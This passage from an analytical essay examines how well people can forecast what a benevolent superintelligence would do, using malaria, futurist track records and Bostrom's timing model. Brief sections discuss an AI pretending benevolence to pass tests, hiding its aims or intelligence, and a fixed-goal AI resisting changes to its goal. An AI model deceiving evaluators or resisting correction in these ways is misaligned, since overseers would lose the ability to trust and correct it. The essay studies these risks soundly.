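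The two samples differ in how sweeping the predictions are, which probably matters. Neither man picked people for their accuracy, but a list of famous futurists favours those with sweeping visions. Many of Clarke's predictions were about details of rocketry, and in some of his correct ones he expected progress to be fairly unexciting.

Luu also grades more strictly than Arb. He judges each prediction as written, including its date, and counts near misses as wrong. He doesn't score statements that something "may well" happen, because they can't be wrong, but Arb marked some such statements right. Counting every near miss and ambiguous case as wrong lowers Asimov's score only from 44% to 35%, and Luu accepts that the three writers would still beat his futurists. Discarding the vague predictions that Arb marked right would lower the scores further, but Luu didn't regrade the whole set, so it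 is unclear by how much.

They also disagree about how to combine the volunteers' ratings of Kurzweil. The volunteers rated each 2019 prediction from 1 (true) to 5 (false), and 12% of the ratings were "true". Luu instead averaged the ratings for each prediction and found that only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true". But averaging pulls divided ratings towards the middle, so it also reduces the share of "false" verdicts, from 52% to about 30%. Luu objects that volunteers could skip predictions, which distorts a simple count of ratings. This is a serious problem for the 2009 set, which had only about three ratings per prediction, but it seems minor for the 2019 set, where 24 of the 34 volunteers rated every prediction.

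Even if graders agreed on every score, they might disagree about which scores were good. Getting four out of ten predictions right is impressive if each had a 5% chance of coming true, but poor if each had an 80% chance. Karnofsky admits that he has no numerical benchmark and relies on how surprising the correct predictions seem. He is impressed by Asimov's 1964 prediction that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014. Luu finds that Kurzweil's correct predictions were mostly safe ones, such as the continued use of cochlear implants.

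Karnofsky co-led Open Philanthropy at the time, whose staff had produced long-range AI forecasts, and he argued that people should take such forecasts seriously. For that purpose, even a 50% chance of being right is enough. Luu asked whether people could rely on the forecasters' methods, and his answer was mostly no. These positions are compatible. Karnofsky cites a 2002 paper in which about 45% of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000* were judged accurate. That is a useful record for someone making contingency plans. But if Kahn and Wiener were 90% to 95% sure of each forecast, as the researcher Luke Muehlhauser reads them, they were badly overconfident.

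Luu thinks detailed knowledge of a subject separates good forecasters from bad ones. His examples include Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s and the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his nine predictions about computing right. His claim seems plausible, but Luu chose these people from memory because he already thought they had done well.

### Nuclear weapons and borders

The political scientist Philip Tetlock has better data, because his forecasters gave probabilities. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scores forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that various national borders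 would change.

Tetlock and colleagues scored each answer by the Brier score,

(f − x)²,

where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. Predicting no change every time would have scored about 0.08. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, which is no meaningful difference, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast with distance in time.

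So some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. But the study had only four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and its topics were chosen because they change slowly. Forecasters had to round their answers to the nearest tenth, so 65% of the answers were zero. The specialists may have done better on nuclear weapons because they knew which governments wanted a bomb and had the means to build one. Border changes can depend on wars or collapsing governments, which are harder to predict.

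### Recent forecasts about AI

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks to humanity with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. The institute scored the short-range questions in 2025. Four of them concerned AI's results on two mathematics tests, a broad set of exam questions and a test of reading long passages. On average, the experts had given the actual results a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For example, the experts had given AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Systems from two companies reached that standard in July 2025.

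These four errors probably aren't fully independent, because the same general progress in language models raised all the scores. But the mistake extended beyond one tournament. In 2026, the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its AI panel was substantially underestimating progress.

*AI 2027* made the opposite error. Early in 2026, its authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They estimated that progress on its numerical measures had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, an event predicted for the end of 2027, 32 months after publication, would take about 49 months and happen in spring 2029. During 2025 they had already pushed back their own dates for automated coding, but in April 2026 they made them earlier again.

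People should be wary of forecasters who grade themselves, as Kurzweil's marks suggest, but these authors at least concluded that the pace they had predicted was too fast. Their grades cover events less than a year after publication, so the grades offer almost no evidence about whether the cures and the end to poverty in the scenario's favourable ending will happen.

### From capabilities to people's lives

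The best evidence of forecasting skill comes from predictions about whether a capability will arrive at all. Across Arb's three writers combined, 51% of predictions about technology alone came true, compared with 35% of those about its effects on the economy or culture. *Futurism's Track Record* similarly concludes that futurists were far better than educated opinion of their time at judging what would become feasible, so long as they respected known physics. It is a forum post based on its author's impressions from reading old predictions rather than a study. A commenter on the post adds that hardly anyone predicted antibiotics or the web. Hit rates don't capture such failures because they only count predictions that someone made.

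Forecasts of *when* a capability will arrive are much weaker. Futurists have usually been too early, while the tournament's experts and superforecasters were too late about AI, so always adding or subtracting a few years wouldn't fix the forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala suggest that people can predict the results of steady work better than the arrival of new insights. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) notes that long-term progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been impressively regular, even though nobody could predict the individual breakthroughs. That gives some support to forecasts of how long a vaccine trial will take, but much less to forecasts of when a new kind of vaccine will be discovered. Even regular trends can stop. Alvin Toffler based *Future Shock* (1970) on trends such as ever-faster travel, several of which were about to end.

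People have an even worse record on what a technology will do to daily life. Dixon correctly expected phone lines to get cheaper but concluded that homes would have a great many of them. People bought mobile phones instead. Early enthusiasts for airships expected them to capture cities and sink navies. In 1955 WHO began a campaign to eradicate malaria, relying largely on the insecticide DDT and effective drugs. It freed some countries from the disease but mostly left out tropical Africa, and WHO gave up the goal of worldwide eradication in 1969. The 35% figure doesn't prove that people have no skill at predicting such effects, since we don't know how well a sensible guesser would have done on the same questions.

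There is almost no evidence about whether people can predict which changes will be welcome. None of these studies scores such predictions separately. Toffler made one when he claimed that rapid change was already causing a real sickness that would spread, but his claim was too vague to grade. *Futurism's Track Record* finds that futurists were poor at guessing which feasible products would become popular. That is related, but people can buy something and still wish nobody had invented it. Researchers could get better evidence by asking forecasters today what share of parents in a region will approve of a gene drive five years after its release, and then surveying the parents.

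### When the machine chooses the method

Skill at predicting human technology may not carry over to a superintelligence. Clarke could foresee worldwide satellite communication because he understood rockets and radio and knew that people would want to talk to each other. Someone forecasting a superintelligence's work against malaria may not know the science it will use. Dixon's mistake about phone lines would also be easier to make, because a superintelligence would have many more technologies to choose from. He was right about the cost of one technology but wrong about which one people would choose. Similarly, a forecaster could correctly predict the price of bed nets but wrongly expect the AI to buy them.

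Forecasters would also get little practice. Armstrong and Sotala summarise research showing that experts do best on repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and worst on unique ones where they never learn whether they were right. Tetlock's specialists could study decades of government attempts to build bombs, but there are no earlier superintelligences to study.

The old record may be too pessimistic. The physicist Gerard O'Neill argued that people could have safely predicted the car without knowing about the petrol engine, because steam would have worked too. Yet he also predicted many space colonies by about 2010, and none exist. One explanation is that plenty of people wanted cars enough to pay for them, but nobody was determined enough to build the colonies. A benevolent superintelligence would, by assumption, be determined to reduce malaria deaths, so a forecast that they would fall might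 be safer than most past forecasts about people's lives. However, none of these track records can test that assumption.

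## What confident forecasts do to decisions

People act on forecasts about superintelligence long before anyone can check them. Someone who is sure that AI will end malaria may buy fewer bed nets today, accept more risk to get the AI sooner, or try to write a favourite cure into its goals. These decisions can be mistakes even if AI does eventually end malaria.

### Planning the victory party

Most people think their values are good, so they find it easy to predict that a benevolent AI will agree with them. An enthusiast for genetic engineering expects it to release a gene drive against mosquitoes, while a conservationist expects it to leave wild species alone. They are repeating an old argument about gene drives without having learned anything about the AI.

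In 2004, Yudkowsky expected his proposal for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) to start many arguments about whether it favoured Democrats or Republicans, although nobody knew how to make an AI reliably pursue any goal at all. He compared this to holding the victory party before winning the battle. He thought that if the builders didn't solve the technical problem, the AI would probably kill everyone, whatever their moral views.

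He therefore required members of SL4, a mailing list about advanced future technology, to donate to the Singularity Institute before arguing about what CEV would decide or what kind of world it would create. A donation of $10 bought 48 hours of argument, $50 bought a month, and $200 bought a year. For $1,000, a member could speculate until superintelligence arrived. Past donations counted towards the total. Members could still discuss the technical side or point out problems for free, but he promised to bill anyone who disguised speculation by adding "which could be a problem if".

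Yudkowsky was fairly confident that humanity's improved wishes wouldn't let infants grow into something other than human adults, but he wrote of a list of ten such questions, "I would not get ten correct answers."

The best argument against the fee is that people often find faults in a design by asking what it would lead to, as Thomas Cederborg did when he found the flaw in the parliament of delegates. The fee has an exemption for pointing out problems, but it is hard to separate that from speculation. Yudkowsky also accepted that somebody has to choose a good goal eventually, since a project could solve every technical problem and still fail at that step. He mainly objected that people spent their time on the part that was most fun to argue about.

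Yudkowsky also suggested a useful check, which is to imagine that terrorists whose values you detest are programming a superintelligence and sincerely want to avoid a terrible mistake. They won't agree to adopt your values, but they might agree to ask what they would want if they knew more, and to include everyone else's wishes too. Yudkowsky tried to follow the advice he would give them. A forecaster can similarly ask whether someone with opposite values would make the same forecast from the same evidence. Both sides of the gene drive dispute could predict that a benevolent AI would reduce malaria deaths, but they would probably disagree about how.

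### Waiting to be rescued

At a summit on AI and energy on 1 October 2024, an interviewer asked Eric Schmidt, a former CEO of Google, whether the world could meet AI's demand for energy and still keep pace with its climate goals. According to ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway*, Schmidt replied that people weren't organised to meet the goals, and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than constrain AI. Computing's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses climate goals* adds that he expected AI's "enormous needs" to swamp efforts to cut emissions. Disconnect's *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI*, a hostile account, notes that Schmidt funds the think tank that held the summit.

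Schmidt conceded that AI's energy needs would be a problem, and he expected firms to become more efficient to avoid large power bills. He wasn't telling people to stop cutting emissions, but he combined a forecast that people will miss their climate targets with a hope that AI will solve climate change, and together these can make present efforts look pointless. The forecast doesn't support that conclusion, because missing a target by a little does less harm than missing it by a lot. The hope supports it only if AI is likely enough to succeed.

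How likely it has to be depends on what is at stake. Suppose that acting now costs c and prevents a loss of L, and that AI has a probability p of preventing the same loss later at no cost. Someone who waits should expect to lose (1 − p)L. Waiting is cheaper only if

(1 − p)L < c, which means p > 1 − c/L.

To justify not acting, the chance of rescue has to exceed 50% if the loss is twice the cost of acting, and 90% if it is ten times the cost.

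That is a demanding standard, because several things must all go right. The AI has to arrive in time, be benevolent, be able to solve the problem, and get enough cooperation from people to carry out the solution. Someone who gives each of these a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should put the chance of rescue at 0.9^4, or about 66%. They would have to be more than 97% sure of each to reach 90% overall.

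Damage may also build up during the wait. DSHR's Blog's *1.5C Here We Come* (2024) quotes a news report on United Nations figures, which says that fewer than four more years of emissions at the 2023 level would use up what the world can emit while limiting warming to 1.5°C. If waiting causes an irreversible loss of d, the required chance of rescue rises to 1 − (c − d)/L. If L is ten times c and d is half of c, the required chance is 95%. Once d is as large as c, waiting is never better than acting now.

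If superintelligence arrives in 2032, it might be able to remove carbon dioxide from the air, but it presumably couldn't bring back a child who died of malaria in 2027. So even a very confident forecast for the 2030s is no reason to buy fewer bed nets now.

Waiting makes more sense when people can still act later. If they could wait a year without harm and then solve the problem themselves for 20% more, waiting would save money on average if the chance of AI solving it within that year was above about 17%. Forecasts about AI should also affect long-term investments. A health ministry planning a malaria drug factory that would take twenty years to recover its cost should consider the chance that a vaccine will make the factory useless.

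### Haste and coercion

Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict future knowledge, and he also attacked politicians who try to rebuild society from a blueprint. He thought they couldn't know enough to foresee the effects of changing everything at once. He also saw no scientific way to settle which ideal society is best, so he expected people with rival blueprints to end up using force against each other. He preferred to fight definite evils one at a time, and malaria would be a good example. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned that people who believe a perfect society is possible can justify almost any sacrifice to reach it. He thought the sacrifice would be for nothing, because values such as liberty and equality conflict and no society can fully achieve them all.

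Karnofsky doubts that the risk of justifying bad means is a good reason to avoid imagining utopias. He opposes the idea that the end justifies the means, but points out that many people who care only about the present accept it. Strong views about what should be legal today seem to carry the same risk, yet few people think that nobody should hold them. He concludes that justifying bad means is a different topic from picturing a good future.

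Imagining a good future doesn't seem to commit anyone to coercion. A confident forecast is more dangerous because it lets people weigh a huge benefit against the harm they are about to do. If the benefit is decades away, they will do the harm long before anyone learns whether the forecast was right.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows how forecast benefits can enter such a calculation. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, roughly 1% of them from malaria. Bostrom considers only the interests of people who are alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would reduce everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live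 for another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years, on average. If launching the AI has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. More generally, the limit is

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ measure the quality of life before and after.

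The limit depends heavily on the forecast benefit. Bostrom considers the cases of 1,400 and 60 years, and the table's other two rows apply his formula to different benefits. Malaria kills roughly one in 200 of the people born each year, mostly young children who might have lived another 60 years, so ending it would add three or four months to the average life.

| What a successful launch brings | Average years left | Highest risk that still raises life expectancy |
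|---|---|---|
| An end to malaria and nothing else | 40.3 | 0.7% |
| A 1% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise no change | 53.6 | 25% |
| Twenty extra years | 60 | 33% |
| 1,400 years | 1,400 | 97% |

Ending malaria is the benefit people can forecast most confidently, but it justifies almost no risk. Nearly all of the 97% acceptable risk comes from assuming that superintelligence would stop ageing, which nobody knows how to do. Even a 1% chance of that would justify a 25% risk of killing everyone, so a reader who mostly disbelieves the forecast could still accept a lot of danger because of it.

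Bostrom then asks how long people should wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. In the simplest version, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the risk at the start and r is the rate at which research reduces it. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. If success brings 1,400 years of life, people should wait about eight months. If it brings only 60, they should wait about eleven years. With a starting risk of 50%, the delays are about nine and twenty years. So people who agree completely about the danger can still disagree by a decade about when to launch.

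Later versions of the model allow for people who value distant years less or dislike gambling with their lives. They also assume that safety research goes fastest once builders have the finished AI to study. In these versions, the best choice is often to build the AI quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that this leaves out future generations and most of what living people want. He guesses that ordinary people wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he has nightmares about policymakers using the paper as a guide. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter complains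 that the choice of ethical framework already determines the answer. Others say that Bostrom neglects fates worse than death, and that ordinary medical research might extend lives without superintelligence.

Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse this perspective all things considered, but that it could be one part of a more plausible view and so is worth working out. He also says that his paper doesn't support any particular policy. That is a fair defence of the exercise, but the critics are right that the headline figure is a poor guide to policy, because if future generations count, extinction is a far greater loss than 40 years for each living person. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

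People can use forecasts of disaster to justify coercion too. Bostrom lists many ways a pause on AI could go wrong. For example, it could push research into less cooperative countries, or governments could become more totalitarian by building a powerful system to enforce it.

In September 2026, some of the people who build AI asked for a slower pace. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would accept such evaluators too. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had quit and warned that AI could kill everyone.

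In January, Amodei argued for limited rules until there was stronger evidence of danger, and criticised people who called for extreme action without it. By September he was more willing to slow down but no less hopeful about medicine. Someone could consistently believe everything in *Machines of Loving Grace* and still want to wait, because the right pace also depends on how much the extra time would improve safety. In Bostrom's simplest model, with a current risk of 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about two percentage points.

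### Writing the forecast into the machine

Builders who feel sure of what a benevolent AI would do may program that conclusion into it. If they are wrong, they may not be able to correct the mistake. An AI that cares only about a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from changing that goal, because it would achieve less of what it currently wants if they did.

In 1955, many experts expected DDT to end malaria. Suppose they had built a superintelligence and given it the goal of spraying every house in malarial areas with DDT. Mosquitoes in many places became resistant, but the AI would have kept spraying. If the experts had instead asked it to protect people from malaria, it could have switched to another method.

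Yudkowsky complained in 2004 that everyone seemed to have Four Great Moral Principles to program into AI, and that nobody asked what would happen if they had chosen the wrong four. He had made a related mistake himself at sixteen, when he thought that a powerful enough AI would turn out friendly if people simply built it and let it improve itself. He didn't acknowledge the problem until he was twenty. If he had been able to build the machine at sixteen, he might never have had the chance to correct his mistake.

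His remedy was to make correction part of the AI's goal. If people would predictably regret a rule later, the AI should change the rule now. If their wishes were too chaotic to predict, a young AI should leave the problem alone, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

But builders can't leave everything open. To ask humanity what it wants, they have to decide whose wishes count, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Leaving decisions to humanity can also be dangerous. He saw a real possibility that 80% of people would remain selfish even after the AI had extrapolated their wishes, and that they would vote to exclude the other 20%. The builders could prevent that with a permanent rule, if they chose the right one.

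One compromise is to require less agreement for stopping something than for doing it. Yudkowsky first suggested this, but before finishing his essay he decided that it could make the builders' early mistakes too hard to undo. For malaria, such a rule might forbid the AI from permanently altering a wild species without very broad support, while leaving it free to choose among vaccines, drugs and nets. More people would probably die under this rule if a gene drive turned out to be the best option, but people could still release the gene drive later if they changed their minds.

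### Good deeds as a test

Someone who expects a benevolent AI to end malaria may conclude that an AI that ends malaria must be benevolent. But an AI with other aims might do the same to win people's trust. Suppose an observer gives each kind of AI a 50% probability, and thinks a benevolent one would end malaria 95% of the time and a pretender 90% of the time. Seeing malaria end should raise the observer's probability that the AI is benevolent from 50% to only about 51%, which is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90).

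More specific expectations can make the test favor a pretender over a benevolent AI. Suppose inspectors announce that a benevolent AI would release a gene drive within a year. A benevolent AI might well find a better method, so perhaps it would release one only 20% of the time. A pretender that had read the announcement might do so 90% of the time. If the inspectors initially think the AI is 50% likely to be benevolent, seeing a gene drive should lower that probability to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.90), or about 18%. Yet inspectors who trusted the test would approve the AI. They would also reject a benevolent AI four times out of five, because it had done something they didn't foresee.

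Amodei warned in January that AI models could develop dangerous traits in training that don't appear in tests, because models are known to behave differently in different circumstances. He also said in an interview that everyone in Washington would know if a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" existed. Haggstrom objects that a superintelligence with bad aims might hide its intelligence as well as its aims.

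Tests may not measure an AI's risk very precisely, even when the AI isn't trying to pass them. Bostrom's model includes tests that an AI fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe, so an AI with a 20% risk passes a given test 80% of the time, and one with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time. Such tests usually identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The model doesn't include an AI that passes on purpose.

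People will still have to judge an AI partly by what it does, and some behaviour is better evidence of benevolence than curing a disease. Examples include helping people inspect it, accepting a shutdown, and behaving well when it believes nobody is watching, since these would often work against the aims of an AI that was only pretending to be benevolent. Bad behaviour can also be more informative than good behaviour. An AI could have many reasons to cure malaria, but it is hard to think of a benevolent reason to secretly falsify the death figures.

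### What people miss without a forecast

Refusing to forecast benefits can distort decisions too. In Bostrom's formula, if life after superintelligence is neither longer nor better than life now, the highest acceptable risk is zero. Someone who leaves the benefits out because they are too uncertain is in effect confidently forecasting that there will be none.

Karnofsky argues that people who consider only how badly the future could go will make skewed decisions. If they find the idea of a utopia absurd, they may also stop thinking about humanity's long-term prospects and consider only the next few years. He looked for social scientists who study what very good future societies might be like, but the only relevant field he found was a branch of literary studies. At its small annual conference, several people told him they had come because it was close by, and many seemed to use "utopian"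 as an insult. By contrast, social scientists have written extensively about auctions. A visit to one conference isn't strong evidence, but the neglect he describes seems real.

Amodei wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* for a similar reason. He wanted to give people "something inspiring to fight for", and thought that both those who want to speed AI up and those who worry about its safety had failed to do so. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) covers the long warning about AI's dangers that Amodei published in January. Even in that warning, he wrote that a "hugely better world" lay beyond the dangers.

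People don't need a detailed forecast to see what is at stake. The number of people malaria kills is reason enough to want a benevolent superintelligence, and to care whether it really is benevolent.

A hopeful forecast can also be a reason for patience. Suppose that a good future would last a million years, each equally valuable, and that a year's delay would eliminate one of them. If all of those years count, the delay would be worthwhile as long as it reduced the risk of losing that future by more than one in a million. But a parent whose child has malaria this year could lose the child because of that delay.

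## How to forecast under this much ignorance

A health ministry that won't guess what a superintelligence would do still has to decide how many bed nets to buy and whether to build a drug factory. It needs forecasts that are vague enough to have a good chance of being right but specific enough to guide these decisions.

### Stating the conditions

Nobody could show that the forecast "A benevolent superintelligence would end malaria" had failed, because it leaves out most of what would affect the result. The forecaster should say what the AI can do, since one that only answers questions might do far less about malaria than one that runs laboratories and pays nurses. The forecaster should also say which account of the good the AI follows, whose consent it needs and when the result should arrive. It often helps to count the years from an event, as Amodei does with the arrival of powerful AI,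 because a delay in building the AI then doesn't make the forecast wrong.

The forecaster also has to choose a measure. The ICIR reports confirmed partial resistance to artemisinin in four African countries, while TRT World's *New tools against malaria save 1M lives but threats persist, WHO says* reports confirmed or suspected resistance in at least eight. A forecast that resistance would reach six countries could be right or wrong depending on the count. Published percentages can also mislead. allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026) reports that deaths among children under five fell by almost 60% between 2024 and 2025, but it also says they fell from over 2,200 to around 1,300, which is a drop of about 41%.

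Conditions can also make a forecast impossible to disprove. If malaria continues, the forecaster can say that the AI wasn't truly benevolent or that governments didn't truly cooperate. Forecasters can reduce this problem by choosing conditions that outsiders can check without looking at the result, such as whether the AI had a budget and whether governments let its health teams in. Benevolence is the hardest condition to check this way, since people would judge it mostly by what the AI did.

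### Physical limits first, methods last

A forecaster can start with physical limits, because they apply to every plan the AI might choose. For example, a gene drive can't spread faster than mosquitoes breed and travel, and a drug can't help a child who hasn't received it. The forecaster can then consider the AI's aims, which for almost any benevolent AI include fewer malaria deaths. The next step is to consider constraints such as consent and money, which rule out some plans but don't determine which one the AI will choose. Methods come last because people can be fairly sure what a capable agent will achieve while knowing little about how it will do it.

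People can mistake a custom for a physical limit. Testing a vaccine is slow partly because of biology and partly because of rules that governments could change. A forecaster who treats all of the delay as fixed will underestimate how much the AI could help.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman suggest deciding how specific to be by valuing a statement according to how informative it would be if true, weighted by the probability that it is true. A forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% may be more valuable than one of 3% to 12%, even though the wider range is more likely to be right.

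A forecast's usefulness depends on the decision it informs. A ministry planning a drug factory needs to know whether demand for malaria drugs will collapse, but not why. A laboratory choosing which mosquito species to alter needs to know which method will be used against malaria, and a forecast about superintelligence probably can't help with that.

### Claims that need an account of the good

Forecasters should check whether a claim holds under several accounts of what is good for people. "Fewer children would die of malaria" passes this test, but "the AI would release a gene drive over people's objections" depends on how much weight the AI gives to consent.

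Averaging over the accounts can hide this difference. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to accounts under which the AI would release the gene drive with 90% probability, and 60% to accounts under which the probability is 10%. The average is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 42%. Someone who heard only that figure might think more research on mosquitoes would settle the question, when the answer depends mostly on what the builders meant by "good". It would be better to report the 90% and the 10% separately.

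Accounts that agree could still share a mistake. Metzinger imagines an AI that concludes people would be better off not existing, which shows that even the claim that survival is good depends on a premise. But Karnofsky expects most of his readers to agree that less disease and poverty would be better, whatever they think of utopia, and that seems right.

### Ten likely steps

A detailed story about a gene drive might need ten things to go right:

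1. The AI designs a drive that works in the laboratory.
2. A trial on an island succeeds.
3. Regulators approve it.
4. Neighbouring countries agree.
5. Somebody pays for the release.
6. The altered mosquitoes breed well in the wild.
7. The mosquitoes don't evolve resistance to the drive.
8. No other mosquito species takes their place.
9. The parasite doesn't adapt.
10. Health workers find and treat the remaining cases.

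If each step has a 90% chance and the steps are independent, the whole story has a probability of

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35, or 35%.

The steps probably aren't independent. For example, a successful trial would make both regulators and neighbours more likely to agree. The probability that all ten steps succeed could be anywhere from zero, if no two ever failed together, to 90%, if they always succeeded or failed together. Forecasters can avoid this problem by estimating the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying those estimates gives the right answer whether or not the steps are independent.

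Someone can doubt every detailed story about how malaria will end and still reasonably expect it to end. If the AI had four independent ways to end the disease, each with a 35% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.65^4, or about 82%.

### Why detail makes a story seem likelier

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the suspension would happen. Both events together can't be more probable than the suspension alone, because the suspension happens whenever both do. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the suspension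 alone.

They found a similar effect among 245 students. On average, the students put the probability of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2%, and the probability of an earthquake in California causing such a flood at 3.1%.

Tversky and Kahneman think this happens because people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are. An invasion of Poland would be a good reason to break off relations, and that strong connection raises people's estimate of the chance that both will happen.

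One objection is that different people answered the two versions. Those who read about Poland learned of a possible cause that the others may not have considered, so they could reasonably give a higher number without either group making a logical error. This may explain part of the result, but the error also appears when the same people see both options. In the best-known example, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and 85% said she was more likely to be a "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" than a "bank teller". Some might have taken "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist, so the researchers added "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to that option for 75 other students. 57% still rated the combination as more likely.

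Counting cases helps people avoid rating a combination of events as more likely than one of those events alone. In a question about a health survey, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 *and* had had a heart attack than for men who had had one at any age. Among students who estimated numbers out of 100 men instead, 25% made this error. The rate was 11% among those who also estimated how many of the men were over 55 before estimating the combination. A forecaster could likewise imagine 100 worlds with a benevolent superintelligence and estimate in how many malaria ends, in how many the AI releases a gene drive, and in how many both happen.

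Stories are still useful for finding possibilities. In *The Precipice*, a Future of Life Institute interview about his book of the same name, the philosopher Toby Ord recommends Greg Egan's science fiction for this reason. He values such stories less as predictions than as examples that together cover a wider range of futures than readers had considered. Reading ten of them should widen someone's range of forecasts without making them more confident in the most vivid one.

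### Distant forecasts as warnings

Yudkowsky proposed that an AI working out what people would want should "be conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" He imagined an 80% chance that people's far-future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thought that chance might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

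His reason is that avoiding one narrow future leaves nearly all the others open, whereas steering into one gives up nearly all the others. So an AI should need more agreement and more confident predictions to steer into a narrow future than to avoid one. He later had doubts about building this rule into the AI's starting procedure, but it is still a sensible habit for forecasters.

For example, a forecaster might conclude from a long and uncertain argument that people in 2200 will regret the loss of a mosquito species. That could justify starting a captive colony before anyone releases a gene drive. An equally uncertain argument that people in 2200 will want twice as many mosquitoes wouldn't justify breeding them now.

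The rule works best when following the warning requires little sacrifice. Keeping a captive colony requires little, but if malaria were left alone for a century at the 2024 death rate, about 61 million people would die. The precautionary principle has a similar problem. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025) roughly describes it as giving priority to avoiding possible catastrophes, even if that means giving up substantial benefits. With gene drives, both acting and waiting could be catastrophic, so the principle doesn't clearly favour either.

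### Is it easier to say what the AI would not do?

Some negative forecasts are easy only because they rule out something narrow. If the AI's main method against malaria is equally likely to be any of ten, a forecaster can predict for each one, with 90% confidence, that the AI won't choose it. But one of those ten forecasts will be wrong, and together they don't indicate which.

There is also a better reason why it's easier to predict what the AI won't do. A forecaster needs only one available alternative that is clearly better to predict that the AI will reject a plan, but predicting that it will choose a plan requires grounds for thinking that the plan beats every alternative, including ones nobody has thought of. Unknown alternatives can only strengthen a prediction that the AI will reject a plan. For example, a benevolent AI wouldn't stop malaria by locking everyone indoors at dusk for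 life, because bed nets and vaccines achieve much of the same good without taking away people's freedom.

The gene drive is a harder case, because whether vaccines and nets are better than the drive depends on how the AI weighs consent against the extra deaths from not using it. The forecast that the AI would not release a gene drive over people's objections therefore depends on the account of the good just as much as the opposite forecast does.

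Narrowing a forecast helps a little. "It would not release a gene drive without testing it first" seems safer, since it may be impossible to recall the modified mosquitoes. Even this forecast could be wrong if the AI could predict their effects so accurately that a trial would add nothing. A negative forecast also needs an end date, because a forecast that the AI will never release a gene drive can never be confirmed.

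### Deciding in advance what would count against the forecast

People who trust an AI can explain almost anything it does as wisdom they don't yet understand. It is harder to do this if they have written down what would lower their confidence. For instance, a forecaster might be 80% sure that an AI is benevolent and free to act. If so, the forecaster expects malaria deaths to halve within ten years with 90% probability, and otherwise with 30% probability. If the deaths don't halve, the forecaster's confidence in the AI should fall to

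(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 36%.

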